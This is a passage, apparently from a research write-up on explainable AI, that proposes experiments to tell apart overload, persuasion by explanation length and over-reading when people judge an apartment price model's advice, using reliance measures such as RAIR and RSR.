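After each decision, researchers could ask participants how many bathrooms the apartment had and whether the model accounts for bathrooms that take up too much of the space. They could also vary the explanation.

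| | After accepting the price, people would | A change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | fail to recall the three bathrooms | Showing the weights in steps or on request |
| Persuasion by length | recall them, but trust a longer explanation even if the extra words add nothing | Cutting the extra words |
| Over-reading | recall them, but believe that the formula takes the small floor area into account | Saying that it doesn't |

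The most useful test of persuasion would pad an explanation with sentences that contain no new reasons. If padding raises confidence as much as new reasons do, people are responding to length. Padding could also overload people, so researchers would need to check that they still remembered the facts of the case.

The pattern of reliance would also help distinguish persuasion from overload. Persuasion should make people accept more advice, both good and bad, which raises RAIR and lowers RSR. Overload should make it harder to tell good advice from bad, which could lower both measures. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights followed the model less closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. That fits overload better than persuasion, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

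The remedies can also work against each other. A note on what a chart leaves out may keep readers from inferring too much from the chart, but it makes the explanation longer, and some readers may trust the model more after reading about its limits. A trial of such a note should therefore include wrong advice and count how often people reject it.
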